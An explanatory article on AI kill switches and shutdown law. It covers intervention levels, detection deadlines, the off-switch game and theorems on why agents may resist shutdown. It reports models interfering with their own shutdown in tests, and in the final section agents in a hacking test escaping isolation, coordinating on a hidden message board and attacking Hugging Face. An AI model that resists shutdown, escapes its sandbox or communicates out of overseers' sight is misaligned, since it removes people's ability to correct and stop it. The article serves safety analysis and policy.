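# Guardrails for worst-case AI scenarios: kill switches, preemptive legislation and their limits

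## What a kill switch is and what preemptive legislation does

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), a kill switch is any prepared means of quickly stopping or restricting a running AI system. Engineers in other industries call this an emergency shutdown. The term covers anything from a company suspending one customer's account to a government ordering a developer to take its best model offline. It includes graduated measures short of a full stop, such as slowing a model or removing one of its capabilities. Preemptive legislation is law that a legislature passes before the harm it addresses has happened. A kill switch helps in an emergency only if somebody has already built it and somebody has the authority to use it, and in 2026 several legislatures considered writing both requirements into law.

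### Emergency shutdown in industry

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts with refineries and chemical plants, where emergency shutdown is standard equipment. Protection there is layered. An ordinary control system keeps the process within limits. If a reading drifts past a set point, an alarm alerts an operator. If that does not help, a separate safety system automatically closes a valve or cuts the power. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants the safety system to be independent enough of the control system that one fault does not disable both.

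Industrial stops also vary in scope. *Shutdown Level Hierarchy & Shutdown Philosophy*, a guide for instrument engineers, ranks them from level 6, which stops a single piece of equipment, to level 0, at which everyone abandons the plant or platform.

Even so, safety shutdowns can fail. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a failed level sensor kept the alarm from sounding, and then the independent safety switch failed to stop the incoming flow. The tank overflowed and an explosion followed (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016, *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*). This was a comparatively simple case, because the engineers who designed the tank's protection knew what the danger was, where it was and which flow they had to stop.

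### Why an AI service has no single plug

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to produce outputs or actions is called inference. A large commercial service runs inference on many machines, with many copies of the weights, and its operators spread those machines over several data centres with backup systems that save the work if something fails. The Indian Express (2026) gives this as the first reason why nobody can simply switch off such a service. This design keeps the service running through a power cut, and also through a clumsy attempt to shut it down.

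A kill switch is harder still to build for an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, so that it can take actions as well as answer. The connection is made by ordinary software called a harness, which stores the agent's instructions and notes, sends the model a description of the current situation, carries out the action in the model's reply, and repeats the process. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, often on several computers. If OpenAI cuts it off, it can send the next request to Anthropic, then to Google, then to a Chinese model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop an agent.

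He is right that stopping a model and stopping an agent are different tasks, but his claim seems too strong. The harness still needs access to each model, and the agent still needs access to the systems it is damaging. People can often cut off either one without affecting the rest of the internet.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so copies of these open-weight models run on machines the developers don't control. A kill switch on a developer's premises cannot stop those copies. This also creates a legal problem, because it is unclear who should have the duty to shut them down. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that a remote stop works on a local machine only if it can reach the machine and the owner has not disabled it.

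The British government gave a similar reason for rejecting a statutory kill switch. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that it "cannot simply turn AI off" because somebody could develop and host the same model elsewhere. That is a strong argument when a criminal wants a capable model and does not care which one. It is much weaker when one agent is already doing damage through one provider with one set of stolen passwords, because that agent can be stopped without stopping AI everywhere.

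### Intervention levels

Even if there is no single plug, someone can interrupt a system at many points. Feldgoise and colleagues call these points intervention levels, and they call whoever has technical control at a given level the intervention owner. The owner need not be the company that developed the model. For a commercial AI service, the main levels include the programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, and the serving software, which loads the model's weights and divides the work among machines.

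| Level | What a stop does | Who controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Suspends one customer | The company selling access | That customer's legitimate work |
| Programming interface | Refuses requests to a model | The developer, or a cloud company reselling the model | Products that depend on those requests |
| The agent's tools | Revokes passwords and digital keys | The organisation running the agent, or the owners of the systems it uses | Other tasks using the same keys |
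| Serving software | Ends sessions or unloads the model | The developer or the cloud host | Up to every user of the model on that service |
| Network | Blocks an address or isolates a site | Data-centre operators and internet providers | Anything from one connection to a whole site |
| Chip | Disconnects a chip or withholds permission to run | The chip's operator; in some proposals an outside licensing body | Every job on that chip |
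| Data-centre power | Cuts the electricity | The site operator or the power supplier | Everything in the building without backup power |

Stops at the same level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data centre's owner can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

Some of the narrowest kill switches are controlled by the organisation that runs the agent. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The company says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This is only the vendor's claim, but the principle behind such products is sensible. As TechTarget's *Why businesses need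 an AI agent kill switch* describes, the switch runs in separate software, outside both the harness and the model's reasoning, so that the agent cannot overrule it. It is less clear who gets to use the switch. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the case of an agent inside purchased business software, where both the vendor and the customer's head of IT have a claim to control it.

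A narrow order can also affect far more people than it targets if the developer has not built a way to block only those people. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not tell them apart from other users, so it disabled access for everyone, Mondaq reports.

Cutting the power to a data centre is technically easy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in one building could be "trivially easy". He doubted whether the company would do it, since cutting the power stops every customer's work in that data centre and exposes the company to claims. Switching off individual chips is a different problem, because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place and has no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025)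 therefore proposes a chip that works only while it keeps receiving fresh authorisation.

The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues say a provider can block a malicious customer of a commercial model by address or at the programming interface, while an agent that has escaped a contained environment without its operator noticing may require several broader stops at once and much more coordination. Before anyone issues an order, they say, someone has to establish where the incident comes from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify that the stop worked. Answering these questions may take longer than the shutdown itself, for example at night with the owner in another country.

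The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

### Four steps and a deadline

Any stop has four steps: detect, decide, act and restore. A person or a monitoring program detects the danger, someone with authority decides what to stop, and the intervention owner acts. Afterwards, somebody restores the service or chooses not to. Plant operators learn a similar sequence, "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how safeguards against an AI catastrophe could fail, uses nearly the same sequence for AI. In the four steps above, understanding is part of deciding. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it need not be complete, because an automatic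 limit can act on a warning sign that nobody has yet explained.

The stop succeeds only if the first three steps fit inside a deadline, with the clock starting when the harmful activity starts:

**detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm becomes irreversible**

Industry calls the right-hand side the process safety time. In *Process Safety Time*, EEMUA, an association of industrial plant users, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it by dividing the distance between the alarm setting and the danger point by the speed at which the reading rises. One of their examples is a compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), the crew would have ten minutes. The guidance they cite allows a human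 operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. The scenarios they simulated left far less time, so they concluded that an alarm that relied on a human response could not count as protection in those scenarios. Such a plant needs an automatic trip. Even when there is enough time, HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten.

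Their estimate counts time from the alarm. That makes sense for a compressor, because a thermometer registers heat whether or not anyone suspects trouble. AI systems have no equivalent instrument for harmful behaviour, and detecting it may well take up most of the total time.

In a hypothetical case, an agent begins quietly corrupting a company's records. Staff take three days to notice, managers take six hours to decide what to do, and technicians take one hour to cut the agent off. The agent is stopped after 79 hours, but the damage becomes permanent after 48, when the last clean backup is gone. An instant switch would reduce the total to 78 hours, and an instant decision as well would reduce it to 72, which is still a day late. If the decision and shutdown still took seven hours, the company could save its records only if staff noticed within 41 hours. Engineers would want more margin.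 A common rule of thumb, which Dearden (2022) discusses in *SPECIFYING SIF RESPONSE TIME*, keeps the response time of an automatic safety system under half the available time. Applying that rule here would require staff to notice within 17 hours.

OpenAI has a procedure for pausing its agents, following their attack on another company in July 2026. Axios reports that an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Staff therefore pause when in doubt, which is the right default if pauses cause little disruption. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but detecting an incident the company has already studied is an easy test for a new monitor.

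The time needed to restore a system is not in the formula, but it affects the decision time. A manager can order a pause that takes a minute to undo on fairly weak evidence. If the stop will take down a hospital's booking system for a week, the same manager will want proof, which takes hours to collect. The practical reason for graduated measures is that a manager can order the easily reversed ones sooner.

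### What "just switch it off" takes for granted

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the simple argument for an off switch assumes that people recognise the danger in time, that the danger lies in parts someone can reach, and that stopping those parts creates no greater hazard. They do not claim that these assumptions are usually false. All three can hold when a system has clear boundaries and its operators have tested the shutdown procedure.

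The available results on how well monitors recognize attacks are poor. Anthropic reported on monitoring for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, using 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time, which leaves twelve that it caught in some trials and missed in others. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary use. They do show that a monitor can miss the same attack ten times in a row, and that rerunning it doesn't solve this problem.

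A kill switch does not reach copies on other people's machines, and it does not undo the effects of outputs that have already been acted on. If an agent has sent fraudulent payment instructions to a bank and the bank has acted on them, shutting down the agent prevents further fraud but does not reverse the payments. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, and a kill switch normally stops only the component.

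Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. Some chemical processes become safe when the power goes off, but others need continued action, such as emergency cooling, and HSE warns that this active protection depends heavily on utilities that may fail in an emergency. An AI system that schedules hospital staff or balances an electricity network would be closer to the process that needs cooling. An organisation can come to depend on such a system so much that it has no workable way of operating without it, even though it keeps the legal right and the physical means to switch it off. Fallback systems and staff who still know the manual procedure reduce the harm from a shutdown, and so does stopping only part of what the system does. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a data officer at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that organisations should know which credentials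 each agent holds, so that they can revoke its access to one system and leave the rest of its access in place.

A kill switch is also a target for attackers. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with guaranteed government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised parties exploit the same access. The comparison is loose, as the article acknowledges, because the chip put secrecy at risk rather than availability, which is the concern with a kill switch. Still, an attacker who took control of the switch for a widely used model could cause a serious outage.

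### Law before the harm and law after it

Preemptive legislation applies to developers whether or not their models have ever hurt anyone. For example, a statute might require every large developer to show that it can shut its models down. The alternative is liability, under which a court makes the responsible party pay after the damage. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports one such case, in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

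An advantage of liability is that legislators do not have to predict harms. Courts judge what happened, and companies choose their own precautions knowing that they may have to pay. Liability works badly for the worst cases because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, and payment cannot undo some harms. Preemptive law can require precautions before the harm occurs, but legislators must describe in advance what they are guarding against.

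Kill switches and preemptive legislation can support each other. A duty to build a kill switch does not by itself give anyone a reason to use it. Vermeer argued in USA Today that if the people in charge of the switch are not liable for damage when they fail to use it, it may never be rational for them to do so.

Federal preemption, the rule by which US federal law overrides state law, is different from preemptive legislation, which is passed before harm occurs. A single bill can involve both, by setting duties for AI developers before any catastrophe and barring the states from adding their own.

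### Harms that nobody listed

A rule can fail to cover an unanticipated harm in three ways. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, sorts AI laws by the harm they address, the design of the intervention and the actor they target, and the three gaps roughly match these categories.

A statute that lists specific harms may not cover a new one. For example, a law that lists biological weapons and attacks on the power grid would not apply if thousands of trading agents belonging to different firms emptied a bank in an afternoon. A general trigger, such as "imminent catastrophic harm", would cover that case, but it would give officials more discretion and companies less warning of what the law requires.

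A law may also miss a known harm that arises in a new way. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from July 2026, covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach behind the bill began inside a test. The bill may therefore miss the harm its drafters had in mind. Defining an incident by its damage, wherever it began, would close that gap.

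A known harm may also come from an actor the rule does not cover. Laws of this kind usually aim at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and each law sets its own threshold. If the threshold is $100 million in training costs, a cheaper model that does the same damage falls outside it, and so may a person who modifies an open-weight model. To cover these cases, the legislature has to lower the threshold or place duties on someone at another intervention level, such as the cloud company, because defining the harm better would not change who is covered.

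All three also slow the response. A harm that is on no list takes longer to detect because nobody is watching for it, and officials who are unsure of their authority take longer to decide.

### Why legislatures took it up in 2026

Kill switches were already an old idea by the summer of 2026. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, had vetoed a bill requiring them about two years earlier, but that debate had lacked an actual incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later. Congressman Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, argued that powerful systems can "resist human intervention" and that the federal government needs clear authority to shut them down. In September researchers who had left OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that AI could soon be able to destroy humanity,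 and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. On 18 September Newsom ordered a panel of experts to study the kind of switch the vetoed bill would have required, and blamed the federal government for failing to create any meaningful oversight.

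## The off-switch game and whether a system would accept being stopped

The stops described so far are imposed from outside, for example by revoking a password or cutting the power. In *The Off Switch*, a set of talk slides, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell calls the usual difficulties "ordinary" engineering challenges: a stop may be expensive, and people may find it hard to tell whether they need one. He contrasts these with an "extraordinary" challenge, that the system may act to prevent its own shutdown. The action time, normally the shortest part of a stop, could then become the longest.

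Researchers have worked out conditions under which a machine would have a reason to accept being stopped. In their theory, a machine "prefers" an option if it reliably chooses it, and its "goal" is whatever its choices tend to bring about. Neither word implies feelings or a will to live.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stephen Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems that a machine could resist being switched off without a programmed survival instinct, which some people have said it would need. Staying switched on is useful for nearly any other goal, he reasoned, so a machine that plans well enough will plan to stay on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it more briefly: "you can't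 fetch the coffee if you're dead". A plan for fetching coffee is more likely to succeed if it also keeps people away from the switch.

The argument works best for a machine that pursues a single goal without limit. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that a machine may have several goals, and that staying on can serve one while damaging another. If the coffee machine also gives weight to what people want, switching off on request may serve its goals better overall. The fact that staying on would help a machine therefore doesn't establish that it will avoid shutdown. That conclusion also requires an assumption about what the machine's goals are and how it weighs them.

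In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a property that developers would want, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

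Soares and colleagues tried to achieve part of this by adjusting the machine's utility function, the numerical score it gives to each outcome. They found that, at best, the adjustment makes the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. This is weak protection, because an indifferent machine has no reason to repair a broken switch and could disable a working one for a trivial convenience.

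### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes another approach, in which the machine is unsure what people want. The paper models one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It aims to do what is best for the human but has only probabilities for U.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without waiting for the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

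A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Writing E for the expected value, the average over all cases weighted by their probabilities, this gives:

**value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0) = value of the better of acting and switching off**

The inequality holds because the human knows U and decides case by case, while a robot that does not wait must make one choice for all cases.

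Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. In the last row of the table, the human makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (probability 0.6) | If the action is bad (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, human never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
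| Wait, human errs one time in four | +7.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

If the human never errs, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected loss that the human's veto prevents (0.4 × 10). This is a version of a standard theorem that free, reliable information never makes a rational decision worse. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains slightly by leaving its switch alone, because acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

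For this to work, the human's decision has to depend on U, and the robot has to treat a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. If the switch went off at random, waiting would give the robot only some fraction of the value of acting, so it could never beat the better of its other two options.

### How reliable the human has to be

Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

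**0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e**

Acting is still worth 2. Deferring is worth the same when the human's error rate, e, is 0.4, and above that the robot prefers to act without asking. This threshold equals the robot's own chance of doing harm if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size and acting looks better than switching off, the robot defers only to a human who errs less often than it would.

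This is a demanding standard, because a robot that is 95% sure of its plan stops deferring once the human errs more than 5% of the time. At HSE's assumed error rate of one in ten, it would bypass an ordinary plant operator.

Unequal stakes can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 but −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting is then worth −0.1, slightly less than switching off, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 19.9e, where e is the probability that the human decides wrongly. Waiting remains the best option until the human is wrong almost half the time. A machine that maximizes expected value therefore has good reason to let even a fallible human decide when there is a small chance of disaster. This helps with worst-case planning only if the machine takes the possibility of that disaster into account.

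A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures its uncertainty. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its next best option, is then:

**σ² × (how closely the human's choice tracks U) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)**

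"How closely" means the average rise in the chance of approval for each small rise in U. More uncertainty favours waiting. A strong prior opinion and a human who often overrules the robot for no good reason favour acting or switching off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that both assumptions are typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

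Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to let the child switch the car off. But in their model the machine itself estimates how competent the human is, so if it wrongly rates a competent operator as little better than a toddler, it will bypass her too.

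### Machines that have stopped learning from people

If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting. Suppose it is sure that the action is worth +10. Acting is then worth 10, and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the chance that the human wrongly stops it. Waiting is therefore worse if the human ever errs. So the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone depends on its remaining uncertainty, and a robot that studies people for long enough may have very little left. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

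A machine that is certain about what people want has the same incentive to bypass the human whether it is correct or mistaken, and people need an off switch mainly for when it is mistaken. Two replies seem right but don't help in that case. One is that stopping a machine that has correctly learned what people want would be a loss, because it would do good by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that knowing what people value does not settle every case, because the human may know a fact about the situation that the machine lacks.

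Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a machine with sources of information other than the person at the switch may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act. In the worked example, disabling the switch would be worth 6 if the machine could then learn U fully and without any loss, while waiting for a fallible human is worth 6 − 10e. Any human error would therefore favour disabling the switch.

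A developer could build a machine that always stays very uncertain, but it would be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more as the number of possible actions grew. A company selling the machine would therefore have a commercial reason to make it more decisive.

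The case for the machine waiting for a human decision is stronger when the human knows something it does not, but when the machine knows more, a sensible human can make the wrong decision. For example, an AI system running a chemical process may have worked out that a temperature gauge showing dangerous heat is broken. The operator does not know this, so she reasonably reaches for the switch. If the system can explain and she believes it, there is no reason to bypass her. But she may have no way to tell a true explanation from one that merely keeps the system running. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases with private information. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes these cases as closer to high-stakes deployments, where an AI system may know more than its overseers.

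### Interruptions during training

The robot in the game starts with its beliefs already formed, but a real system has to learn, and interruptions may affect what it learns. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each delivery, and staff stop it whenever it takes a corridor where people are working. Some learning methods score each route by what happened on it, including interruptions. The robot could learn that the corridor leads to less reward, or that it completes more deliveries when the staff are somewhere else.

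In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that certain learning methods avoid this distortion, a property called safe interruptibility. They studied "off-policy" learners, which estimate how much reward the best behaviour would earn even while behaving differently, so an interruption that temporarily changes the behaviour need not change the estimate. With some limits on how often interruptions occur, such a learner arrives at the same best policy as if nobody had interfered.

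Orseau and Armstrong's work on whether interruptions distort learning is useful for developers, who want to interrupt a machine in training without teaching it to avoid interruption. It does not guarantee that the finished machine will accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this work complementary to their off-switch game, which they use to study whether a machine's best policy leaves the switch enabled.

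### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game assumes that the machine's goal is the human's benefit. Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, does not want safety to depend on this assumption, because nobody yet knows how to make machines that always do what people want. He looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why such an agent is difficult to design.

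One theorem shows that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The theorem assumes that the agent plans at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, favours better chances of better outcomes, and cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button.

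That would do no harm if the agent had no preference either way, but another theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely be neutral. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is also indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. Then it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six. In the rest, it has a reason to influence the button.

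The remaining theorem shows that an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control the button later. If Thornley's fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will forgo today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. Greater patience makes an agent more useful, but it also makes the agent willing to give up more to stay on.

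To guarantee that an agent will accept being stopped, developers have to build one that violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. An obvious one to target is the condition that the agent does not care about tampering as such. Developers could penalise tampering in training until it stopped. Thornley doubts that this gives real assurance, because the agent may have learned to avoid only the methods penalised in training, and nobody can measure whether its aversion would hold if tampering offered a large enough gain.

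Thornley's own remedy drops a different condition, completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal. People often do neither. Someone torn between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea usually stays torn if the seaside hotel offers a ten-euro discount. If the two had been exactly equal, the discount would have decided it. Thornley wants agents to leave runs of different lengths unranked in this way, while still preferring better results among runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to find as many facts as possible in whatever time it had, but would have no reason to give anything up for more time.

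Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained small agents on this principle in simple grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Their reward scheme encourages the agent to choose each available length equally often. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to do this almost perfectly and to collect nearly as many coins as possible at each length.

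Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much value. If a short game offers one coin and a long game ten (invented figures), an agent that chooses each game half the time collects 5.5 on average, while an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects ten. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Part of that loss comes with the safety property, since Thornley wants to avoid agents that always spend resources to get more time. But Thorstad has a point that more time is often worth having, for instance when an agent must maintain its own equipment to finish useful work.

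Thorstad also doubts that the theorems describe the emergency people worry about. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and an agent that gives weight to human wishes would also consider ignoring the request bad in itself. This argument assumes that the agent gives weight to those wishes, which Thornley tried to avoid assuming. The two disagree mainly about how much concern for people training can reliably produce. Thornley thinks full alignment may be out of reach, while Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of it and still heed an emphatic warning.

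*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It models shutdown as a special case of a machine assisting a human whose preferences it must learn, and treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

### A machine whose goal is to shut down

In the off-switch game, people have to judge correctly when to press the switch and then press it. Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that they may misjudge the system, or may keep a dangerous one running because it is profitable. Building on earlier work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, he proposes making shutdown the machine's main goal and useful work its second. Developers would make shutdown too hard for a machine of the expected ability to achieve,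 so it would do the useful work instead. A machine more capable than they intended would reach the button and turn itself off.

The design has two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button is just outside it. Any ability that would worry the developers should also be enough to get out of the inner sandbox. For example, if they fear that the machine could gain open access to the internet, they can set up a website that triggers shutdown when the machine visits it. If they fear that it could manipulate people, they can set puzzles about what other people are thinking. These puzzles are easier than real manipulation, and solving them opens the inner sandbox.

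Of the four steps of a stop, the machine itself would detect the danger, decide and act, and people would decide whether to restore it. That would remove most of the delay. Conitzer acknowledges that a great deal would have to go right. He sketches an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous machine under his scheme, which rests on four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must try out a machine between those two levels before building anything stronger. That machine must use its escape to press the button at once. People must then stop building stronger machines.

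Each assumption could fail. Developers may not anticipate every dangerous ability, so a machine could acquire one that the inner sandbox does not test for. Abilities may also jump, with no weaker machine to give warning. A machine that had learned in training to finish every task might postpone its shutdown until the work was done, or it might pursue shutdown destructively, in Conitzer's extreme case by blowing up the world. After a successful shutdown, a company racing its competitors may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the machine, and repeat this until the safety valve no longer works.

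Even a working shutdown could do damage if it comes late. Conitzer describes a machine that fails for years to reach its shutdown button and finally succeeds after people have come to depend on it. To avoid this, he suggests escape puzzles that a machine solves either immediately or never. He presents the scheme as an additional failsafe. That seems right, because even an incomplete set of tripwires might catch a machine that the other precautions missed.

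### From incentives to trained models

In all these results, whether a machine has an incentive to leave its switch alone or disable it depends on its beliefs and preferences. The mathematics cannot establish which conditions a particular trained model meets. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards rather than writing in a value for U, so what it will do in an unfamiliar situation is an empirical question.

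Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bridge this gap in 2023. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the model's behaviour in training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals would favour carrying on. On Thorstad's reading, the chance that the model chooses shutdown is at most one half when there is a single suitable alternative, and it falls quickly as more are added. He rejects the assumption that the goals are equally likely, because models do apply what they have learned to new cases. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. What a model learns from past shutdown requests could carry over in the same way, though researchers would have to test how reliably it does.

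Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, according to the review of earlier work in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). Thorstad cautions that the most thorough study he found used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in follow-up tests on three leading models. His caution is fair, but an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the clearest wording. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) concludes that engineers have made real progress on the problem of systems resisting interruption but have no robust solution. Some US bills would treat interference with shutdown as a trigger for government action.

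Even good test results would not settle whether a system would accept being stopped. Biyani and colleagues point out that their method measures whether a model complies once a shutdown request arrives. A model that had prevented its operator from making the request would count as fully compliant.

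## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents and the companies' own pauses

An AI system can accept a shutdown request only if somebody makes one. In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for three days without OpenAI noticing. Its staff began stopping the agents six days after the attack ended.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The test environment was supposed to keep each agent off the internet and away from the other agents. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

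### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates. In late May an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working alone left notes for one another. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and noticed a message board, but the on-call responders advised there was no need to stop the run.

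On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The next day investigators found signs that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access on 8 July.

People at OpenAI had noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack, but the steps that followed failed. In June the staff looked at the right evidence and let the run continue. In July they stopped the tests, but restarted them after repairing only the weaknesses they knew about, which did not make the agents less likely to look for new ones. OpenAI says the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the July outage, although colleagues had seen one in May and again in June.

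The June decision probably looked more reasonable at the time. Staff expect agents in a hacking test to set off security alarms, so an alarm can simply mean that the test is working. A better rule would stop the run whenever an agent touches anything outside the machine it has been told to attack, however ordinary the activity looks. OpenAI is now drafting escalation rules along these lines, covering unauthorised contact between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

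### How the attack ended

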